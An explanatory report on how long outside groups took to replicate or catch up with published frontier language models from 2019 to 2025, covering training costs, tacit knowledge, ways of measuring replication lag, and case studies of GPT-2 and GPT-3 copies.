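# How long outside groups took to replicate published frontier language models, 2019 to 2025

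## What a group needs to copy a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The program writes by choosing a likely piece, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A few well-funded laboratories built the best-known models, among them OpenAI in the United States, which makes the GPT series, and DeepSeek in China. These laboratories have often described a model in a paper while keeping the model itself, or the means of making it, private. Between 2019 and 2025, outside groups repeatedly tried to rebuild such models from the published information. Replication means training a new model to the published design of an existing one and coming close to the original's performance on the same tests. Emulation means using a different design to build a model of similar or better ability.

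### The stages of training

A group starts with an architecture, the plan of the model's calculations. Almost all current language models are transformers, stacks of similar layers that each multiply their input by large tables of numbers. These numbers, called parameters or weights, start out random, and training sets them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes OpenAI's GPT-3 as a transformer with 96 layers and 175 billion parameters.

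A tokenizer converts text into numbers that a language model can process. It cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. OpenAI's list for GPT-2 had about 50,000 entries.

The group then has to collect training text. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues took 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept 570 gigabytes. They trained a classifier to favour pages that resembled collections they already trusted, removed near-duplicates, and added books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to. They chose the proportions by judgement, and the training run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but through less than half of the filtered Common Crawl.

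Pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage, teaches the model to predict this text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. After each batch of text, an optimization procedure adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as someone choosing blindly among 20 equally likely words. On the Penn Treebank, an old collection of newspaper text, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 35.8 and GPT-3 had one of 20.5, so the loss fell from about 3.58 to 3.02. A group copying a model can use its published perplexity as a target, provided the group tests on the same text.

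OpenAI's papers on GPT-2 and GPT-3 described models that had only been pretrained, but later models usually go through more stages of training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the full training sequence for a recent family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text, then on smaller sets richer in mathematics, code and long documents. Next came supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers, and direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers where one is better than the other. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program scores the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The order of these stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026), which follows several open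 models from stage to stage, includes Apertus 1.5, whose developers put reinforcement learning before preference optimization.

### The computing bill

A short calculation gives the cost of pretraining, and Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set it out. In a dense model every parameter takes part in processing every token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 floating-point operations (FLOP). Working backwards from the error to find how each weight should change takes about twice as much, another 4. A run with N parameters and D tokens therefore needs about

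C ≈ 6 × N × D FLOP.

For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues multiplied 6 by 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens and got 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. They left out attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, because it typically adds less than a tenth to the total. For a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few of many sub-networks, the calculation includes only the parameters in use. Researchers have differed on whether to count the parameters that represent the vocabulary, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains, but at GPT-3's size this changes the total by less than 1 percent.

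A machine running steadily at 10^15 FLOP per second would need about ten years for that much arithmetic. OpenAI used part of a large cluster that Microsoft provided. By 2025 a research institute could do the same amount of computation. Ettinger and colleagues had 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, each processing 1,960 tokens a second for their 32-billion-parameter model. By the 6ND rule, that cluster would finish GPT-3's arithmetic in nine or ten days. Their utilization, the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the run achieved, was about 41 percent. A group that achieves half that utilization pays twice as much for the same model, so even the computing bill depends partly on skill.

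### What a developer can publish, and what it cannot

A developer can release a model in pieces, and each piece takes a different job off a copier's hands.

| Published material | Work it spares a copier | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Choosing the design, size and training settings | Writing the software, gathering data, training |
| Training code | Writing software that splits one model across many chips | Gathering data, making the code run on other machines, training |
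| Data | Collecting, filtering and mixing text | Training |
| Logs and intermediate checkpoints | Guessing whether a run is healthy | The run itself |
| Weights | All of the training | None, to use the model; nearly all, to make another |

A paper can supply much of what a group needs to copy a model. Brown and colleagues published GPT-3's layer count and width, its learning rate and batch size, the schedule for changing both during training, and the share of each data source. A group copying the model arguably didn't need all of this, because Kaplan and colleagues had found that the loss hardly depends on a model's shape once its size is fixed. In their tests, a network of 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. The data was harder to recover. Two of GPT-3's five sources, which together made up 16 percent of the training mix, are described in the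 text only as "two internet-based books corpora", and nobody could reassemble them from that description.

Who gains from a release depends on what it contains. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that code mostly helps less able groups, since strong engineers could reconstruct it from the paper, while weights mostly help groups that cannot afford the training. They also argue that publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but not to have made it themselves. Weights are unusual because someone who downloads them has the model without having learned how to train one. A group that can only query a model can still use distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

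Logs are useful because a training run can go wrong without obvious signs, and a group with the original model's loss curve can check its own run against it early on. Ettinger and colleagues released their logs along with the data, code and checkpoints from every stage. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) announces a similarly full release for a mixture-of-experts model on AMD hardware, but doesn't mention logs.

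A group copying a model has to find its own chips, because no release includes them. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. This covers applying a recipe they had already worked out on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, and mistakes cost extra. Brown and colleagues could not afford to retrain GPT-3 after they found that a bug had left some test material in its training data, and a group with borrowed computing has even less room for error.

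A release also doesn't include the staff who built the model. The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors, and its list of contributions credits different people with writing fast chip-level code, saving memory, splitting the model across chips and tuning the cluster. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that one participant in a discussion of GPT-3 compared such projects to particle accelerator experiments, which need many people with different backgrounds. These people learn some of what they know only by trying things. Ettinger and colleagues ran each stage after pretraining several times because they could not work out the best settings for a given model from theory.

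### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that practitioners have but their papers do not convey. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how they keep their balance.

The classic study of what this does to copying is *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which followed the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the laser in 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins, a sociologist, found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The equipment was cheap by the standards of physics, and anyone who had made the simpler version before could make another in a few days. Yet Collins met nobody who had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had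 tried. Laboratories succeeded after visiting and telephoning one that had a working laser, or after a longer exchange of people, which accounted for four of the twelve links Collins traced. People who had all the details but had never built the laser could not pass the skill on.

In a *Physics Today* Q&A (2021), Collins explained a common failure in building a laser from a circuit diagram. The diagram shows a wire running from a capacitor to the top electrode. Builders who had only the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long, and its inductance kept the laser from working. Those who had visited a working laboratory made a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The source laboratories did not always know what mattered either. One supplied equations for the curve of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed precise machining.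 A laboratory that tried this found it impossible, while an American one had complete success with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Collins admitted that the case was unusually well suited to his argument. The British laboratories also competed with one another and sometimes withheld information, and a member of the Canadian laboratory remarked that an article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. So the delays came partly from skill that nobody could write down and partly from details that people preferred not to share. Also, unlike an electrode, a training program can be copied exactly, and much of the craft of training models ends up in such programs.

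One view is that a paper reveals most of what a group needs to know to copy a language model, and that the remaining obstacle is mostly money. Brown and colleagues described GPT-3 as a "relatively straightforward scaling up" of earlier work. On this view, loss falls predictably as models, data and computation grow, small design errors do little harm, and a published success removes the biggest uncertainty, whether the method works at all. Another view is that a paper reveals little to people without the skill to train such models, because they will lose months to unstable runs, badly filtered data and idle chips.

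The cases give rough evidence of whether a published paper is enough to copy a model or whether skill is the bottleneck. If the paper is enough, a group with funds should need little more than the time to gather data and train the model, and the result should perform about as well as the original. If skill is the bottleneck, groups with plenty of computing power should struggle or produce a worse model until they get working code or hire someone who has done it before.

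### OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI had to act on a guess about what a group would need to copy a language model. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code because it feared people would use the model to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse and spam.

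When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it conceded that some researchers could reproduce the results and release them. It hoped to limit how many organizations could do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss the implications of such systems. This plan relied on the replication lag, the time between some starting event for an original and some finishing event for a copy. In May, when OpenAI released a larger version, it listed the likelihood and timing of replication by others among the factors it had considered.

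OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, the last of four sizes, nine months after announcing it. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, their account of this staged release, that secrecy could not work as a lasting strategy because motivated groups could replicate the results anyway. By then, students had trained their own copies. In *OpenGPT-2*, the write-up of one copy, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI's delay relied on the models being difficult to replicate. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. OpenAI kept to its schedule even after others had released larger models, saying it wanted to give the field a complete test case.

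Shevlane and Dafoe thought the critics had borrowed too much from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually leads to a quick repair, because people's habit of trusting fluent text can't be patched. They also objected to judging secrecy by the most capable adversary. A state might train its own GPT-2, but many others who would misuse the model lack the staff or the computing power. Withholding the model delays them only until someone who can copy it puts the weights online. A delay of two years gives researchers time to build detectors and platforms time to prepare, but if the delay is only a few months, the original developer has done little more than let someone else publish first.

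## How to define and measure a replication lag

The length of a replication lag depends partly on the start date and on what counts as a copy. For GPT-3, defensible choices give lags of 7, 12 and 23 months. Under another choice, the lag cannot be measured because nobody had copied the model by that standard.

### Starting and stopping the clock

A developer finishes training a model, announces it, publishes a paper, perhaps sells access, and sometimes releases the weights. These events can be many months apart. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) is a set of case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models. Cottier estimated that OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper about four months later than it could have. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, held back its paper on a model called Gopher for about nine months. Cottier thought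 both companies waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

The right starting date for a replication lag depends on the question. The paper's publication date suits the question of how much the paper reveals, while the date training finished suits the question of how far ahead the laboratory was, though the laboratory may never disclose it. The lag for GPT-3 can't be counted from the release of its weights, because OpenAI kept them private. DeepSeek released R1's paper and weights together, so counting from either gives the same lag.

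The finishing event must be chosen with the same care. DeepMind dates the end of Gopher's training to December 2020 but did not publish its paper until December 2021, so anyone counting GPT-3's rivals in the summer of 2021 would have missed it. Using different events for the two models also shortens the measured lag. The lag was 7 months from GPT-3's paper to the end of Gopher's training, but more than 18 months from paper to paper and, if Cottier is right about OpenAI's delay, at least 11 months from the end of GPT-3's training to the end of Gopher's.

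Who counts as an outsider is also a matter of judgement. Former OpenAI staff who had built GPT-3 founded Anthropic in 2021, and the time they took to build a similar model would measure how fast people can repeat their own work. Microsoft, which supplied the cluster for GPT-3, trained a larger model with Nvidia about a year later. Even Gopher had a senior author, Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. Excluding every project with such a connection would remove some of the most informative cases, so it is better to keep them and note the connection.

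### The formula

Outsiders can rarely compare losses with the original, because they don't have its test text, so they usually compare benchmark scores. Let s(m) be a model's average score on an agreed set of tests and t(m) the date of its finishing event. Let T be the date of the original's starting event, ε the tolerance, and C the set of models that qualify as outside copies. Then

replication lag = min { t(c) : c in C and s(c) ≥ s(original) − ε } − T.

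The lag is the time from the start date to the earliest copy that scores no more than ε below the original. Suppose an original appears in January with a score of 70. One copy reaches 66 in June, and another reaches 69 the following March. With a tolerance of 5 points the lag is 5 months, and with a tolerance of 2 it is 14. With a tolerance of 0 the lag can't be measured yet, because neither copy has reached 70.

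A tolerance needs to specify percent or percentage points. If the original answers half the questions correctly, a shortfall of 2 percent is only one percentage point. The tolerance also needs to allow for chance. A model that gets 60 percent right on a test of 500 questions has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a two-point difference on one such test could easily be due to chance. Averaging over many tests reduces the noise but can hide real differences. A copy that scores 10 points higher than the original on half the tests and 10 points lower on the rest has the same average, even though few people would call it close.

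### Failed and unannounced attempts

The formula gives a number only if somebody succeeds, so an average over several attempts leaves out the unfinished ones and comes out too low. Suppose five groups start copying a model on the day its paper appears. One succeeds after 12 months and another after 24, while the other three still have nothing after 36. The two successes average 18 months. The average for all five would be more than 28.8 months even if the other three succeeded the next day, and the median is above 36. Statisticians call such unfinished records censored. The fair approach is to record them as "more than 36 months", because leaving them out makes copying look easier than it was.

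Groups seldom publish papers about failed replications, so many failures are missing from the record. This makes the average of the known lags too short. Unannounced successes can make a measured lag too long, because the first copy may be earlier than the first public one.

Because the formula uses the earliest success, the lag also depends on how many groups try. If each group has a 10 percent chance of copying a model within a year, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 65 percent when ten groups try independently, even if none is more skilled. A famous model can therefore have a short lag because many groups tried to copy it. A long lag can mean that nobody started for a year, so it helps to record how long each project took as well as when it finished.

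Cottier found only two groups that had openly set out to copy GPT-3. Meta succeeded with OPT-175B, but the largest model from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, fell well short. An average lag over the successful attempts would therefore be based on a single case.

### GPT-3 under rival definitions

Under Cottier's narrow definition, a group replicates a model by training one from random weights with an identical architecture and performance within 2 percent of the original's on the same benchmarks. In incremental research, a group slightly alters an existing method and produces a model roughly as good as the earlier one or better. Most emulation is incremental research. In multiple discovery, two groups reach the same idea or result independently.

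A model that appears after a paper may be a case of multiple discovery, developed without help from the paper. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on scaling laws, another group would have either discovered the laws or built a model with GPT-3's abilities about six months later, with a 90 percent range of 1 to 18 months. If that is roughly right, other groups would soon have built such models anyway, so a short lag after GPT-3 is weak evidence that the paper helped them much.

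Requiring an identical architecture excludes models that were better than GPT-3. DeepMind had trained Gopher within 7 months of the GPT-3 paper. Gopher has 280 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion and outperformed it overall, but it counts as incremental research rather than a replication. Jurassic-1-Jumbo, from the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs, is much closer to the original design, with 178 billion parameters, but it also counts as incremental research because it uses a different tokenizer with a larger vocabulary. Groups that could have copied GPT-3 often had more reason to build something better or at least different.

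Under a looser standard, any model of the same class counts as a replication. Cottier's class included dense models trained to predict text with at least 10^23 FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's total. Apart from Gopher, which was still secret, outside groups began producing such models around May 2021, 12 months after the GPT-3 paper. That month Naver, a South Korean internet company, announced HyperCLOVA, a Korean-language model with 204 billion parameters, though whether it was as good as GPT-3 is uncertain. AI21 Labs announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo in August, probably a couple of months after training it.

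The lag also depends on how the class of models is defined. Defining it by parameter count would give a lag of five months for GPT-3, because a Chinese collaboration that included Huawei had apparently trained PanGu-α, with 207 billion parameters, by about October 2020. But PanGu-α used only about a sixth of GPT-3's computation and was clearly the weaker model.

Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3. Its paper, *OPT* (2022), calls the model "comparable to GPT-3". Cottier compared the two models on the 14 benchmarks with results for both and found OPT-175B about 2 percent less accurate on average, which just met the threshold. But Cottier had chosen 2 percent partly because Meta called OPT-175B comparable despite that shortfall, so meeting the threshold does little to confirm Meta's claim.

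Readers soon objected that people who used OPT-175B found it much worse than GPT-3. In January 2023 Cottier agreed that it was very likely a significantly weaker model overall, and said that a new study would probably not count it as a successful replication. EleutherAI had already fallen short of replicating GPT-3, so if OPT-175B is excluded, Cottier's record, which runs to late 2022, has no replication date for GPT-3.

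| Event that stops the clock | Model | Time since GPT-3's paper (May 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| An outside group finishes training a better model | Gopher | 7 months |
| Outside groups begin announcing models of the same class | HyperCLOVA, then Jurassic-1-Jumbo | About 12 to 15 months |
| An outside group publishes a paper on a better model | Gopher | More than 18 months |
| An outside group publishes a deliberate copy within 2 percent | OPT-175B | 23 months |
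| An outside group publishes a copy that is as good in use | None by late 2022 | No date |

Measuring from the date when OpenAI could first have published would add about four months to each of these lags. The choice of finishing event affects the lags far more, and it also changes which laboratory counts as first.

### Capability lag

Most of the recent figures on how quickly others catch up measure a capability lag, which is the time until any model of a given class reaches an earlier model's score, no matter how developers built the later model. The class is usually open-weight models, which anyone can download. The earlier models are closed, so people can use them only through the developer's service.

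Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, measures model capability with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. A statistical model estimates each language model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so the index can compare models tested on different benchmarks. GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5 scores 150.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In an October 2025 analysis, Epoch AI treats an open model as having caught up once the difference in scores is no longer statistically significant. By this rule, DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored 128, higher than GPT-4, but came out in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4.

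At its release, Llama 3.1-405B was also roughly level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, which Anthropic had released a month earlier. The same open model therefore trailed GPT-4 by 16 months and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by one month. Both lags are possible because the best closed score had risen by only about four points between those two models. When the best closed score rises slowly, a single open release can shorten the measured lag by more than a year.

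Epoch estimated an average lag of 3.5 months, which it reported as about 3, across all the scores that both open and closed models had reached since January 2023. The 90 percent confidence interval ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months. On any given date, the best open model was on average 7 points behind the best closed model.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 with a different procedure. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. To test this, it resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. An open model had plausibly caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. The average lag was four months, or six months if the open model's score had to be strictly higher.

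The rise in the estimated lag from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling behind, because the earlier figure averages over scores and the later one over days, and four months lies well within the earlier confidence interval. The rule for ties also affects the estimate more than the seven months between the two analyses.

The rate at which the top score rises gives another check on the 2026 figure. The best open models were on average 8 points behind, and Epoch AI estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes about seven months, which is closer to the strict estimate than to the headline figure of four.

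The lag also varies with the kind of task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (2026), a running list of findings, includes an October 2026 comparison of cyber capabilities. The best open model on a cyber version of the index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about where the closed models had stood 6 to 7 months earlier. On questions about assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, the lag was about 7 months.

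The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar range in its own tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI, 2026) compared GLM-5.2, an earlier model from Z.ai, with closed models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months.

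### Public and private benchmarks

Developers can train on the questions of a public benchmark, either deliberately or because the questions appear in text from the web. A separate analysis in 2026 therefore compared nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose organizers don't publish the questions. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the releases of the first closed model and the first open model to cross each threshold. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview, a closed model, on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, an open one, on 20 January 2025. Where these were the first closed and open models to cross a threshold, the lag is 4.3 months.

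Open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and about 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Both lags were shortest around the release of R1 and have grown since. The two groups of benchmarks have no tests in common, so the shared trend is probably real.

The size of the difference is less certain. Organizers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions private, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Several private benchmarks are also not fully private, and some developers of closed models have had more access to the questions than others. Both problems would make open models look further behind than they are. However, Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that leading companies do not always release their best models, and it expects both to make its own estimate too short.

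### Why a matched score is not a replication

A capability lag of four months means that another group matched a model's scores four months later, whether or not it reproduced the model's method. In many of these comparisons, no method had been published. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or describe its training data in any detail, so a group that matched GPT-4's scores in 2024 had to develop its own method or take one from somewhere else.

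Open-weight developers have several other ways to keep up. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) argues that people who credit distillation for the progress of Chinese models overlook reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and automatic checks that models practise on. The leading American laboratories pay very large sums for new environments, and laboratories close behind them later buy the same ones at a steep discount. A group that builds or buys an environment resembling a benchmark can raise its score on that benchmark without learning how a rival trained its model. Lambert also suspects that Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks, but he rejects this as the explanation for their success and considers their models genuinely strong.

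A group can also achieve a short lag through long experience. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) traces the model in Epoch's cyber comparison back to the first GLM model, which a group at Tsinghua University released in March 2021, two years before GPT-4. The 6 to 7 months in that comparison measure the gap between two sets of scores, but Z.ai had spent more than five years developing the skill needed to achieve its scores.

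Not all open-weight models come from outside groups. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. If that model matches an older closed model from OpenAI, the capability lag ends even though no knowledge has left the company.

Methods also improve between a model's publication and its replication. Cottier estimated that scaling laws DeepMind published in March 2022 cut the computation needed for a model as good as GPT-3 to about a third. After that, a group that wanted GPT-3's performance had good reason to use a different design. If it matched GPT-3 that way, it would shorten the capability lag without producing a replication.

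A group can also finish a replication and still be behind the frontier. When Meta published OPT-175B in May 2022, Google had already described PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that was much better than GPT-3.

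## GPT-2: copies made from the paper and borrowed code

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and within six months students had trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models to its design. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, finished the first by early June. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, released the second, OpenGPT-2, in August. The students all worked from the same paper, on chips that Google donated. Leahy's model performed far worse than GPT-2, while Gokaslan and Cohen reported that theirs performed about as well. Nvidia, which had its own chips and engineers, described a larger model of the same kind, Megatron-LM, that summer.

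### What the paper left out

The architecture was easy to copy because OpenAI had released a small GPT-2 with its tokenizer and text-generation code. But OpenAI withheld the training code and dataset, and copiers also lacked several training settings. The paper doesn't give the learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights. It says only that OpenAI tuned them by hand for the best perplexity. Leahy was also unsure how OpenAI had changed the learning rate during training and how it had used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it memorizes less.

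| Missing detail | Leahy | Gokaslan and Cohen |
|---|---|---|
| How to clean the web pages | One text extractor; dropped texts under about 20 tokens | The same extractor, a language filter and duplicate removal; dropped texts under 128 tokens |
| Learning rate and dropout | Own guesses | Settings from Grover, an existing model |
| Optimizer | Adafactor, to save memory | Grover's settings |
| How to cut text into training inputs | Joined texts with an end marker, favouring long ones | Grover's code, modified |

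### Leahy's copy

Leahy had taught himself machine learning in his free time and had never used a transformer or a TPU, Google's chip for training neural networks, before this project. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that the work took about 200 hours, mostly in April and May. A Google programme for researchers lent him a cluster that he described as more powerful than OpenAI's, and he trained the model on it for about a week, with interruptions. He spent €600 to €800 on other cloud services.

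Many of Leahy's problems came from the tools he used for training, and even a complete paper on GPT-2 would not have covered them. The documentation for TensorFlow, Google's software for training models, explained how to combine several TPUs by giving the program a list of them. When Leahy tried this, the program crashed. After hours of searching, he read TensorFlow's own code and found that nobody had written the feature. Another time, when a model was too big for the chip's memory, the only error message was "Socket Closed".

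Leahy also changed the optimizer, because the model did not fit in the chips' memory with Adam, the usual choice. He could not see how OpenAI had made it fit, so he used Adafactor, which needs much less memory.

He announced the model before he had tested it properly. In a follow-up, *Addendum* (2019), he admitted that his evaluation code was flawed, that he had mixed training text into the test text, and that his published samples came from a version about halfway through training. He had assumed that his result would match OpenAI's because he had as much hardware and his code was as close to the paper as possible. OpenAI then helped him measure the result. The last column below converts the difference in perplexity into a difference in loss.

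| Test text | GPT-2's perplexity | Leahy's perplexity | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 | 0.85 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 | 2.54 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 | 1.71 |

On Penn Treebank, the copy trailed GPT-2 by about three times as much as GPT-2 trailed GPT-3. Differences in test procedure can't explain gaps this large. The perplexities OpenAI had announced for GPT-2 on the same three tests (18.34, 8.6 and 35.76) are within about 2 percent of the figures in the table. Leahy doubted that his model wrote as well as the smallest GPT-2, which has less than a tenth as many parameters and could already be downloaded by anyone. He had copied GPT-2's size and most of its technical details, but he had not replicated it within any reasonable tolerance.

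Leahy had planned to put the weights online on 1 July unless someone persuaded him not to. He explained his reasons in a long essay and invited objections. Six days later he changed his mind. A LessWrong discussion, *the hacker learns to trust* (2019), quotes his explanation. He had talked for an hour with Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu of OpenAI, whom he found open and respectful, but he still meant to release the weights afterwards. A conversation with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, convinced him that somebody would eventually build a dangerous model, and that researchers needed a habit of respecting one another's safety concerns before then. He thought that overriding OpenAI's decision would weaken that habit even if GPT-2 itself was harmless.

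The model's weakness made it easier for Leahy to withhold it. Commenters pointed out that withholding a model worse than a public one was purely symbolic. Leahy agreed, but he thought the weights might save someone computation on the way to a better model. He had already published his code, so he withheld only the weights.

### OpenGPT-2

Gokaslan and Cohen had no experience with language models either, and they also had to rebuild the training data. OpenAI had built its private dataset, WebText, from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of approval. Gokaslan and colleagues took links with more than 3 upvotes from an archive of Reddit posts. They discarded videos, PDFs and other files unlikely to hold usable text, and removed Wikipedia because many tests draw on it. They then extracted the text, kept only the English, and removed documents that were more than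 50 percent similar to another, based on their runs of five tokens.

The OpenWebText team could not tell whether its filters matched OpenAI's. When OpenAI later published a sample of 260,000 WebText documents, the team found that they ranged from 40 to 1,024 tokens. Its own filter had removed everything under 128 tokens and set no upper limit. The team released its dataset as OpenWebText, which has stayed in use longer than its model. A later guide to training the smallest GPT-2, *reproducing gpt2*, uses a version with about 8 million documents and 9 billion tokens. Anyone who starts from OpenWebText can skip building a dataset, which took up much of both 2019 projects.

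Gokaslan and colleagues based their training program on Grover, a model that Rowan Zellers and colleagues had built to study machine-written fake news. Gokaslan's group changed Grover's code to match GPT-2's training objective but kept most of its settings, since Grover had trained on a similarly large body of text. They estimated that a training run cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, though Google supplied the computing. They tried several times, without success, to reach Radford and the other OpenAI researchers with questions about the model and its evaluation.

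The OpenGPT-2 team reported "similar perplexities over most datasets", a weaker claim than a match within a stated tolerance. The team was evaluating its own model and had been unable to check its test procedure with OpenAI. If the report is right, replicating GPT-2 took about six months, measured from the paper to the copy's public weights. OpenAI released its own full model in November, about three months after OpenGPT-2.

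### Why one copy did better

The obvious difference is that Gokaslan and Cohen had Grover's code, with settings from researchers who had already made a similar model work, while Leahy had to guess his settings. Gokaslan and Cohen presented their success as proof that two students without experience could replicate GPT-2. They were right that it took no specialist training, but they had those settings to start from. If code counts as writing, they built their model from written sources alone, whereas Collins, in his study of the TEA laser, met nobody who had built one that way.

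Two cases aren't enough to isolate the effect of the code. OpenGPT-2 appeared more than two months later, and its makers worked together and with two more colleagues at Brown, whereas Leahy worked mostly alone. He also stopped early. He believed he had found what was holding his model back and that it would be easy to fix.

*How I (almost) replicated OpenAI's GPT-2 (124M version)* (2020) describes a 17-year-old's attempt to train the smallest GPT-2 on OpenWebText, using a donated TPU cluster for a week. The model reached a perplexity of 21, against 17 for OpenAI's, after an eighth as many training steps. Runs with Adafactor were about 5 points worse than runs with AdamW, a variant of Adam, though according to the post, Adafactor's settings may have been at fault. The change of optimizer may therefore have hurt Leahy's model, but a 5-point penalty would not raise perplexity from 9 to 109.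 Leahy blamed his training setup and settings as a whole.

*Reproducing GPT2 125M* (2025) describes a one-person project to copy the smallest GPT-2 using OpenWebText, standard software and rented chips. The copy matched the original on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, but did not match it on LAMBADA or on WikiText perplexity.

### What training GPT-2 costs now

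Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2. Gokaslan and Cohen's copy, OpenGPT-2, cost a similar amount, $50,000. Karpathy compares the original run with nanochat, a small open project for training a chatbot from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2026). In January 2026, a model trained with nanochat beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests after 3.04 hours on one machine with eight H100 chips, at a cost of about $73.

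The cost has since fallen further. RepoPilot, a site that summarizes code projects, lists a 1.65-hour run on 14 March 2026, which would cost about $40 at the same hourly rate. *NanoChat*, a summary of the project, gives $48 for a two-hour run, or about $15 on spare machines that the cloud company can take back at any moment.

These prices are for emulating GPT-2, as nanochat freely changes the original design. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, attributes the fall in cost to better chips, software, algorithms and training text. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, cites two analyses in which the computation needed to train a small GPT-2 fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, which compounds to a factor of roughly 30 over seven years. If the full model followed the same trend, the remaining factor of about 20 in the 600-fold fall in cost came from cheaper,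 faster chips and better use of them.

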